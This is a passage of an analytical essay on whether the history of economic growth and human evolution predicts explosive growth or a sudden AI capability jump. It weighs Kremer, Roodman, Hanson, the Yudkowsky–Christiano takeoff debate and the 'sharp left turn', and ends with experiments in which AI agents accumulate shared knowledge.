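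Kremer's model predicts the ranking better than the exact densities. He chose the value of *g* that gave the right density for the Old World in 1500. With this value, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated figure. This value is also about six times the one he found from world population. He suggests that the estimate for 10,000 BC may be too low and that the Sahara kept ideas from spreading within the Old World. Allowing for both raises the prediction for the Americas to about 0.2. The model correctly predicts that population density in Australia and Tasmania would hardly rise. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that small, isolated populations progressed slowly, but weak evidence that progress was proportional to population.

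### Doublings that take less and less time

We can write Kremer's rule more generally, with *Y* for output (or population) and *s* for a constant:

growth rate = *sY*^*B*

If *B* is 0, growth is exponential, with a constant growth rate. If *B* is greater than 0, growth is hyperbolic, so the rate rises as the economy gets larger. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^*B*, so the next doubling takes 1/2^*B* as long. When *B* is 1, as in Kremer's simple model, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When *B* is 0.55, each takes about 32 per cent less time.

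| Time taken by | *B* = 0 | *B* = 0.55 | *B* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| Second doubling | 1,000 years | 683 years | 500 years |
| Fifth doubling | 1,000 years | 218 years | 63 years |
| Tenth doubling | 1,000 years | 32 years | 2 years |
| Twentieth doubling | 1,000 years | 9 months | 17 hours |
| All doublings together | No limit | 3,155 years | 2,000 years |

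The last row follows because 1,000 + 500 + 250 and so on never adds up to more than 2,000. In general, if the first doubling takes *D* years, all the doublings together take *D*/(1 − 2^(−*B*)) years. Output would be infinite at the end of that time, which is impossible, so any real economy must stop following the curve before then.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. They predicted, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

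### Roodman's estimate

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied the same equation to the value of everything the world produces. For 10,000 BC, he assumed 4 million people living at subsistence on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in total. By 2019, world output had doubled between 15 and 16 times, to $73.6 trillion.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation. A plague, for instance, reduces output at the time and delays everything that people would have built on that output. His preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and half of the futures he simulated from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047. He posted the paper as a preprint in May 2026, but its data end in 2019.

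The estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed size of the ancient economy. When Roodman cut the oldest figures by almost two thirds and later ones by less, *B* fell to 0.49. When he raised them by corresponding factors, it rose to 0.62. The projected year of infinite output moved by only three or four years. His choice of data mattered more, since *B* ranged from 0.43 to 0.63 depending on whether he included the period before 10,000 BC and whether he used yearly figures after 1950.

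Roodman thinks the prediction of infinite output shows that the model leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as the time inventions take to spread or the limits of natural resources. In one simulation he included resources that production used up, and output soared and then collapsed.

Growth may also require a minimum starting level of machines, skills and technology. Roodman simulated an economy in which people, machines, skills and technology all wear out or die and need replacing. He ran it twice, with starting stocks of machines, skills and technology that differed by only 0.3 per cent. The economy with slightly more took off after long near-stagnation, while the other never did. This threshold is a critical value, but the simulation does not show where it lay in real history.

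The model also fits the last two centuries poorly. In an account for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, Roodman describes fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and simulating later growth. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, output was again above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included earlier industrial growth. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past, which is closer to Hanson's view of history than to a smooth curve.

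### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson revised his paper several times, and the figures differ between versions. In the version of May 2000, Hanson fitted three exponential modes to 54 estimates of world output covering two million years:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

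The switch to farming is sharp in this model, which Hanson attributes to farmers and hunters competing for the same land. The switch to industry is gradual, perhaps because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied better tools to farmers.

The three modes fit the data with an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best hyperbolic curve. But Hanson's formula has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple hyperbola has at most three, and a more flexible formula nearly always fits better.

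The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. Hanson explains this by saying that it is still in the middle of a slow transition. Even allowing for that transition, his formula implies that output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but it took 19 years to double from 2000 to 2019. Part of this gap comes from Hanson's data. He used estimates by the economist Brad De Long, who added an extra fourfold increase between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied products.

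Hanson also tried adding four modes together, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. In a test he ran himself, this version did better than the three-mode version he prefers. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while the three-mode version predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

Hanson estimated how fast the next growth mode might be by assuming that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. Output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. For a third case, he compared hunting with the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years, and got a factor of about 150. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next mode.

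That range is narrow only because three ratios happened to be similar, and one of them doesn't involve economies. The four-mode version gives a range of 18 days to four years. In an earlier announcement, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected between one month and four years. In the abstract of what appears to be a later version, Hanson gives an estimate in days and adds that history only "weakly suggests" this.

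His dates for the next transition are even less certain. In the May 2000 version, the three-mode model gives dates between 1976 and 2120, and the four-mode model gives dates between 1963 and 2162. Three of these dates had already passed when he wrote.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

All these models depend on estimates of how fast the world grew thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, examined the evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020). He reports that Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Newer archaeological estimates don't clearly show hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel thinks that a single transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as an acceleration over thousands of years.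 He also thinks that Kremer's model overstates how much early growth came from innovation, because farmers could also produce more by clearing land or adopting a neighbour's crops.

A modest error in one population estimate can change whether population growth appears to have sped up before 1500. Kremer's main figures are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, growth rose from about 0.04 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.06 per cent after. But John Durand's estimates, also in Kremer's appendix, have midpoints of 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500. With those midpoints and the same starting population, growth was slightly slower after AD 1 than before.

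In his reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that without reliable figures for AD 1 we know very little about whether growth sped up between 10,000 BC and 1500. But he argued that this removes only part of the evidence, because growth was faster under farming than before it and clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. He also thought that a few sudden jumps were a more complicated explanation than continuous acceleration with random ups and downs. In his view, people take the jumps seriously mainly because they are used to hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

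Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration after 1500. Crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, gave population a one-time boost in the same period. He added that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown in different ways. For instance, foragers who moved often could hardly accumulate capital.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* is 1, even though any value above 0 makes growth accelerate towards infinity. Using population data up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that *B* was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes 0, which means constant growth, but also values only a little below Roodman's. Roodman accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, but he didn't think this by itself made explosive growth less likely, because a continuing series of ever faster modes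 like Hanson's would also head towards infinity.

Both sides therefore agree that growth sped up greatly after 1500, and the older data are too poor to show whether this continued an earlier trend. Roodman's checks don't settle this, because he raised or lowered all the ancient figures together. An economy that grew slowly at a constant rate until 1500 and then changed once could still produce a value of *B* well above 0.

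### Why the feedback weakened

World population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Open Philanthropy. In Kremer's loop, higher output leads to faster population growth, but this was no longer happening.

A fuller version of Kremer's model explains why this had to happen. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster too to keep income per person at its old level. But families can raise only so many children, so income per person eventually rises. Once people are rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, and population growth slows. Galor and Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* likewise describes an intermediate period in which population growth absorbed much of the gain in output, but income per person still rose, though slowly.

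If ideas get harder to find, technology can keep growing steadily only while the number of people looking for them grows. Otherwise, a constant population can keep improving technology at a constant rate. Kremer found one set of values that fits both the long acceleration and the modern period, and under it technology grows twice as fast as population in the long run. If population growth fell from 1 per cent a year to half a per cent, technological growth would eventually fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If population stopped growing, technological growth would gradually fall towards zero.

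The United States hasn't followed this pattern so far. Roodman notes that its population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing by about 1.7 per cent a year. Americans could also use ideas from a growing world population, and a rising share of people worked in research. That share can't rise for ever, but AI systems that do research could take the place of additional people.

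## Whether the rise of humans predicts a sudden jump in AI ability

Hanson and Roodman projected future growth from the history of economies, during most of which people's brains hardly changed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks an older event is more relevant. Within a few million years, our ancestors became vastly more capable than their closest relatives, and he argues that AI could make a similar jump:

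1. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly.
2. Human and chimpanzee achievements differ enormously. Humans have landed on the Moon, for example.
3. A small improvement in a mind can therefore bring a vast gain in what it can do.
4. AI may pass a similar point, after which a small improvement makes it far more capable.

Yudkowsky made this case in a 2008 debate with Hanson, published in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), and developed it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). The argument matters mainly for what it implies about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Hanson expected a gradual change shared by many inventors. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), puts Yudkowsky's estimate of the length of takeoff at between a few hours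 and a few years.

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent species. The sceptic reasons that because chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with early humans, they should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas, which sounds sensible but turned out to be badly wrong. Yudkowsky explained in the comments that he wanted to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed in advance, and that AI would not arrive the same way humans did.

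Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to show how a small change can have a large effect. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in small steps. After each step, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, because each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average. When the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, that average reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI could have a similar critical value, with progress speeding up if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size and fizzling out if it leads to less than one.

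### How small was the change in the brain?

Yudkowsky estimates that human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. Size alone can't explain the difference in achievements, because chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, as Alexander notes, and nothing dramatic followed from that increase. Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference to how human brains work. He reasons that if scaling up an ape's brain had been enough, evolution would have produced humans much sooner, since natural selection can change an organ's size quickly.

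He also argues that intelligence didn't run into sharply diminishing returns. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking were of little use, people with slightly smaller brains would do best, because they would need less food. Brains grew instead, so better brain designs must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Progress also didn't slow down much, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from the australopithecines to *Homo erectus*.

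This is good evidence against the idea that every step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. It is weaker evidence that the returns on intelligence were rising. Richer food would have made large brains easier to fuel, so brains could have grown even if each addition helped less than the one before. If the cultural brain hypothesis is right, brains grew because there was more and more to learn, and that amount depended on other people as well as on the brain's design.

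The timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Brain size had been within today's range for nearly 290,000 years by the time farming began. For most of that period, people's achievements were things like fire, spears and ornaments, which are far beyond what chimpanzees can do but much closer to a chimpanzee's termite-fishing stick than to a Moon rocket. Most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans therefore arose while the brain changed little, so an improvement in the brain can't be the direct cause of most of it.

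### Better minds or shared knowledge?

Many critics instead attribute the gap between humans and chimpanzees to accumulated culture. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls this gap a "zero-to-one difference" that can't be repeated. Humans acquired symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimpanzees lack. An AI trained on human writing starts with both, so it can't gain them a second time.

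Hanson attributes much of the rise of humans to knowledge that people share across whole economies. In the debate, he imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to make better tools until it can take over most industries. He thought the closest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team was never much more productive than others, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson thinks this happened because a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

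Hanson also pointed out that innovators in farming and industry gained less of a lead over their rivals than the winners of some earlier transitions did. He attributed this mainly to information leaks, which let others copy the best methods. If AI developers can also copy one another, a single project is unlikely to get far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve people's ability to make more tools. A computer mouse helps its inventor a little, but the inventor still has the same brain. Farmers, scientists and computer engineers never used their gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use each improvement to think better about the next. This does distinguish AI from Engelbart's case, but the argument is separate from the one about chimpanzees. Early humans couldn't redesign their brains either, so we can learn little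 from their history about what happens when a mind can redesign itself.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses the objection that learning to share knowledge was a one-time gain. He accepts that humans may have crossed such a threshold, but doubts that they are close to getting the full benefit of sharing knowledge. People share it slowly, through speech and writing, while AIs could copy whole skills from one another. His example is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move. The team played far better than its best members would have alone, but Kasparov still won. If its members could have copied the best player's skill, they might have beaten him. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions, which he admits makes the example much weaker.

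Better sharing may still matter less than the ability to share at all. Suppose a society's progress depends on how much thinking its members can combine. The table gives this amount in units of one person's thinking.

| Share of one another's thinking that people can use | 1,000 people | 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 11 | 1 million |
| All | 1,000 | 100 million |

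In the larger society, going from no sharing to 1 per cent multiplies the total by a million, and going from there to perfect sharing multiplies it by another hundred. On these assumptions, AI could not repeat the original jump, as Vinding argues, but it could still gain up to a hundredfold from better communication.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the cultural explanation gives too little credit to individual minds. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes collective superintelligence, in which many minds work together, from quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter, describes quality superintelligence as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, and compares it to the difference between humans and other animals. Bostrom points out that even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who can't draw on a large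 economy, have many highly developed abilities that are distinctively human.

But people in an isolated band still inherit a language, tools and techniques from earlier generations. The Polar Inuit had brains as good as anyone's, but they could not rebuild their kayaks once the people who knew how had died. Isolated bands therefore show how much people can do without a large living community, but not how much they can do without culture.

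Neither the human brain nor accumulated knowledge explains human success on its own. Yudkowsky plausibly argues that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably never understand linear algebra. Because modern technology required both the brain and the knowledge, there is no obvious way to say how much of the Moon landing each explains. The argument for a sudden jump in AI ability depends on the brain's share being large, which the evidence doesn't establish.

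### What evolution was selecting for

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) accepts that our ancestors' abilities grew suddenly but doubts that AI's will. He predicts that world output will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although the most recent doubling took 19 years. He expects it mainly because, before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world a great deal.

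Our ancestors seem to be a counterexample to gradual progress, since no species slightly less capable than humans had slightly worse technology. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends on other things, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture could go unused for a long time. Alexander compares this to a company with excellent products but no sales department, whose sales soar as soon as it hires salespeople. AI developers, however, are always trying to make their systems more useful. If they make each simple improvement as soon as it becomes available, no large stock of unused improvements should build up.

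In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected that a nearly complete technology often has almost none of the effect of the finished one. An almost critical nuclear reactor existed before the first critical one, but only an hour earlier. Our ancestors also became capable in many new subjects at once through fairly few genetic changes, which he thinks shows that a mind can be improved in this way, whatever evolution was selecting for. The same abilities that helped people make handaxes and outwit one another later let them build nuclear power plants.

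Christiano's answer shows only that one sudden change may have had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. Yudkowsky is right that this doesn't show AI progress will be smooth. He claims that small changes to a mind can have wide effects, but a sudden jump would also require developers to miss those changes until late, and his claim doesn't show that they will. Alexander was persuaded not to give the comparison with chimpanzees much weight, and noted that Yudkowsky kept returning to it despite his own warnings about analogies. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than their arguments suggest, since Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

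Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) why other animals never developed much culture. One possibility is that culture becomes useful quite suddenly as copying gets more accurate. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about 20, and at 99 per cent about 100. If a species' copying improved steadily, the benefits of culture could therefore rise sharply, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

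One reader objected that this applies to each skill separately. It is easier to teach someone to catch a fish than to build a house, so a species would begin to keep different skills at different times, and its total knowledge might still grow smoothly. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive, but thought accurate copying would matter more where some skills depend on others.

Ngo gave this explanation a probability of 40 per cent, and gave 45 per cent to one closer to Christiano's, that selection for culture was weak because using culture takes at least two individuals. An animal gains nothing from being the first to speak if no others can understand it. These numbers are very rough, as Ngo says himself, but they fairly reflect how uncertain the biology is.

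Ngo also doubted that AI developers always find simple improvements quickly. They may spend years looking in the wrong direction while computers get faster. When they find the right idea, they can then use it on far more powerful machines. AI could therefore improve suddenly even though developers had been trying to make it useful the whole time.

### The "sharp left turn"

Some AI safety researchers call a sudden jump in AI ability a "sharp left turn", especially if it makes an AI far more capable in many areas at once while safety methods fail to keep up. They often support the idea by comparing AI training with human evolution. Evolution slowly produced brains, which then learned far faster than evolution could. Training might similarly produce an AI that learns much faster than the training process.

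In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the jump in human ability had a cause that AI training lacks. In his rough estimate, a brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In a species without culture, all of that learning disappears when the animals die, and only changes in the genes remain. If culture preserves one update in 10,000, the next generation inherits about 120,000 updates, compared with a single round of genetic change. Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

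On this account, brains had been learning quickly for hundreds of millions of years, and the jump came when humans stopped losing nearly everything they learned. Pope regards this as a one-time gain that AI already has. Developers train each large model on accumulated human knowledge and use most of their computing power to train that one model. To repeat what happened in evolution, they would have to run a learning process with about a billion times as much computing power as the process that designs it, and then throw away what it learned. Researchers have tried putting one learning process inside another, but in Pope's example the inner process used only 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later work got similar results with nearly all of that inner computation removed.

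Pope's figures are only illustrative, because a change in one brain and a change in a species' genes aren't comparable units. They also fit the archaeological record poorly. On Paige and Perreault's dating, farming came nearly 590,000 years after cumulative culture began, but if culture had advanced 100,000 times as fast as genes from the start, it should have transformed human life within a few thousand years. Most of each generation's learning probably preserved what its parents knew, and only a tiny part added to it. Pope may still be right that culture caused the jump, but if so, the jump took a very long time.

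Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, rejected Pope's account of evolution. Many animals pass on some of what they learn, for example by letting their young imitate them, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. Some brain areas in monkeys contain many neurons that respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit argued that passing on learning is such a large and easy gain that evolution is unlikely to have left it unused.

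Kulveit thought the decisive event might instead have been the start of a new kind of search, in which ideas evolve as they spread between people. Once each person who holds an idea passes it to more than one other person on average, it can keep spreading without being inherited genetically. Ideas then vary, compete and combine much as genes do, but far faster, and this process could have led to better ways to use fire, communicate and trade. If so, human history makes a jump in AI ability somewhat more likely, because groups of AIs might start another new kind of search.

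Kulveit illustrated the difference with a hypothetical magic spell that is 128 bits long and works only if someone repeats it perfectly. Animals might have been able to remember something that long for millions of years, but they would gain nothing until one happened to find the right sequence. In that case, Pope's calculation of how much information a generation can pass on wouldn't predict when the jump came. Kulveit concluded that we don't understand the rise of culture well enough to rule out a similar jump in AI.

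His point about animals is sound, since even bumblebees can learn from others what they can't discover alone. But one reader replied that without symbolic language, none of these channels can carry much general knowledge about the world. Pope could therefore weaken his claim from animals passing on nothing to animals passing on too little for knowledge to build up. This is close to Muthukrishna and colleagues' finding that culture accumulates only when copying is accurate enough. The weaker claim is more plausible than the original, but it no longer supports a specific figure such as 100,000.

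Kulveit's uncertainty also makes it harder to use human history as evidence for a jump, and he said he was sceptical of strong conclusions in that direction too. Pope thought a fast takeoff was possible for other reasons, such as AIs doing AI research. In a separate discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he had found the comparison with human evolution fairly convincing, but less so once he looked at the details, because AI training won't include a sudden cultural shift. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages humans lacked, since people can't add hardware to a brain but can run more and more of an AI. This is a good reason to take fast progress seriously, but it depends on facts about computers, not on human evolution.

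### An undiscovered core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the human brain is evidence for a fairly simple method of learning that nobody has discovered yet. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people have used the same brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets.

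Byrnes thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, lack this core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them. He guesses that once this new kind does anything impressive, making it superintelligent will take 30 person-years of research or less. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, assumes millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes also thinks a single gaming graphics card might be enough to train an AI to human level. If he is right, a small team could build a superintelligent AI before most people noticed its work, even if the AI never improved itself.

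His evidence that a better learning method exists is stronger than his evidence for these numbers. A child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs, so current methods are probably far from the best possible. But billions of people developed science and rockets over thousands of years, each starting from what others had already worked out. A new kind of AI could learn much of this from books instead of rediscovering it. It might still need many experiments and much engineering to go further, and we can't infer from the human example that this would take only 30 person-years.

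One objection is that companies spend so much money on AI that they would probably have found such a valuable method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that people could have had much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

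The example supports Byrnes's point that an important discovery can stay hidden for a long time while many people look for it. He also expects language models to help find the new learning method only in the way that earlier research tools did, but they might contribute much more. The discovery could then be part of progress that was already speeding up, and so less of a surprise. Byrnes replies that he would be just as worried about what happened next.

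### Measured jumps in AI ability

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures how sudden an advance is by counting how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If a record usually rises by one point a year and then rises by ten points at once, the jump counts as ten years of progress. AI Impacts considers large jumps extremely rare across technologies and finds none of the arguments for expecting one in AI convincing, though it treats the question as open.

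A recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at exploiting software flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

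This jump is real, but much smaller than the one in the argument about chimpanzees. By Pope's figures, one generation of culture matched about 120,000 generations of genetic change, or 2.4 million years. The improvement in Mythos was also uneven, even within computer security, whereas humans became more capable in many areas at once. The jump's smaller size and its unevenness both fit Christiano's expectations better than Yudkowsky's.

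The result is still weak evidence about what will happen later. Yudkowsky expects the economy to stay close to its trend until an AI passes a critical point, so the absence of a huge jump so far is roughly what he would predict too. AI has also had larger surprises in narrow areas. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, which used mostly familiar techniques but broke the trend in how well computers played the board game Go.

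A seven-month lead can also be large when the trend is steep. If a skill doubles every four months, a model seven months ahead of the trend is more than three times as good as expected. Steady progress on a measure can also have sudden effects. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about it, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society.

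A change in AI as sudden as the rise of humans might not look like an instant jump on a graph of AI progress. Alexander compares the 7 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees with the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's roughly 70-year history is about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, but it suggests that such a change might appear as several models in a row that were each well ahead of the trend on many different tests. One model that is seven months ahead on one skill is too little evidence to tell whether such a change has begun.

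## How AI systems accumulate knowledge, capital and specialised skill

Researchers can't determine from the history of human brains how fast AI will improve, but they can directly study how AI systems build up knowledge and resources. Most factors behind human technology have some counterpart in AI.

| Human factor | Counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated culture | Training data, trained weights, saved files | One model can learn from far more text than any person could read |
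| Copying a skill | Copying a file of weights | The copy is exact |
| Population | Number of copies running | Depends on chips, not births |
| Language and writing | Text and code | Models can use human records directly |
| Food and fuel | Electricity | Supply can grow without more farmland |
| Metallurgy | Chipmaking | Very few firms can make the most advanced chips |
| Specialisation | Agents with different roles | One model can hold the knowledge of many trades |
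| Capital | Chips and data centres | The machines can replace workers as well as help them |

In Henrich's model, preserving a skill requires a minimum number of learners because people copy imperfectly. An AI system's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds. Copied weights work exactly as well as the originals, so one copy is enough to preserve everything the system learned in training.

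A model can easily lose what it learns in use, because its weights normally don't change while it works. If it finds out why a company's payroll program crashes, its next session starts without that knowledge unless the model or a person saved a note. Developers can also train a later model on records of the work, which takes longer but gives the knowledge to every copy of that model.

Exact copying also has a drawback, since a million copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. There are far fewer different models than copies. Stanford HAI (2026) counts 50 notable models released in the United States in 2025, 30 in China and 5 in South Korea.

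People specialise partly because nobody has time to learn every trade. This limit matters less for AI, but teams of agents can still gain from dividing up work, because several agents can work at once, each can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and a second model may catch the first one's errors.

### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should think of large models more as a new way to use what other people have learned than as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies. On this view, a chatbot that explains how to prune a vine passes on a compressed version of what gardeners wrote.

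This describes well where models get most of their knowledge. It also suggests that AI could change society greatly, as printing did, without being anything like a person. But unlike a library, AI systems now test existing claims and write new ones. If they can also keep what they find and build on it, they are accumulating culture as well as transmitting it.

### Models that check one another

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tested whether small language models could improve by learning from one another. The system, POLIS, used four models with 1 to 4 billion weights each. In every round it generated problems near the limit of the group's ability, and each model tried to solve them alone. The other models checked each solution. Only solutions that every checker approved could enter a shared memory, and the models ranked these by qualities such as clarity. Once 1,024 approved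 solutions had built up, POLIS trained the models on them.

| Average score on four tests | Before | Best method without a group | POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4-1B | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

The four models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 points. For three of them, methods that Zhuang classes as isolated self-improvement could also produce most of that gain. The group itself added 2.9 to 6.5 points.

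Checking was the most important part of the design. Without it, the models learned from their own unchecked answers, and the average score with POLIS fell from 54.8 to 37.8, below the 41.5 they averaged before they started. Removing the shared memory lowered the score only to 49.6. Zhuang also found that a mixed group improved faster than groups of similarly sized models, much as partly separate groups of people did better in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

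The experiment mostly used mathematics problems, where answers are either right or wrong and agreement between several models is a good sign that an answer is right. Agreement would be a much weaker sign for a business plan. On the hardest test, a competition with 30 problems, the best model's score rose only from 7.0 to 10.2 per cent, or about one more problem. POLIS shows that a group of models can learn to use its existing knowledge more reliably, but gives little evidence that the group can discover anything new.

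### Notes that outlive their authors

*TerraLingua* (2026) studied whether AI agents would build on what earlier agents left behind. It put 20 agents in a simulated 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food to survive. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps and could produce offspring. Agents could talk to their neighbours and leave written notes that others could read, edit or destroy. All ran on the same language model, whose weights never changed, so a population could accumulate knowledge only through messages, notes and the agents' short memories.

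The study compared eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps in each. The table gives averages for six of them.

| Condition | Steps the population lasted | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, little guidance | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Told to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| Told only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Longer memory | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and longer memory | 419 | 3.7 |
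| Agents can't read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |

In *TerraLingua*, agents told to be creative wrote the most notes but neglected food and soon died out. In the standard condition, agents often extended earlier notes. One series began with records of first meetings and led to a detailed plan for sharing energy. The longest chain in which each note built on an earlier one averaged 175 notes in this condition and 102 where food was plentiful. The paper concludes that culture accumulates when agents can read one another's notes, face some scarcity, and don't have too much to remember or too strong a push to create.

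The comparison with plentiful food is weaker than it looks. The standard populations lasted four times as long, so they had more time to build long chains. Relative to the time available, chains grew more than twice as fast where food was plentiful. Agents in that condition also had a longer memory, so we can't tell whether the food or the memory made the difference.

Being able to read notes probably helped agents cooperate. Agents that couldn't read them were less altruistic, divided up work less and split into more groups. Yet their populations survived longest, so the notes weren't necessary for survival. Claude models rated most of the notes as containing nothing new. Agents wrote manifestos and set up resource-sharing portals, but their language model's training data must have included such things, so it is hard to tell how much of this culture the agents developed themselves.

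*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using small neural networks that started without any language. In each interaction, one agent chose a symbol for an object, and another guessed the object from the symbol. Both could then adjust, and the listener also learned to imitate the speaker. No agent could see another's internal workings. Populations still settled on shared symbols, and languages that more agents agreed on were easier to learn. This is better evidence that machines can develop a convention of their own, though single-symbol labels are far from cumulative technology.

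### Model collapse

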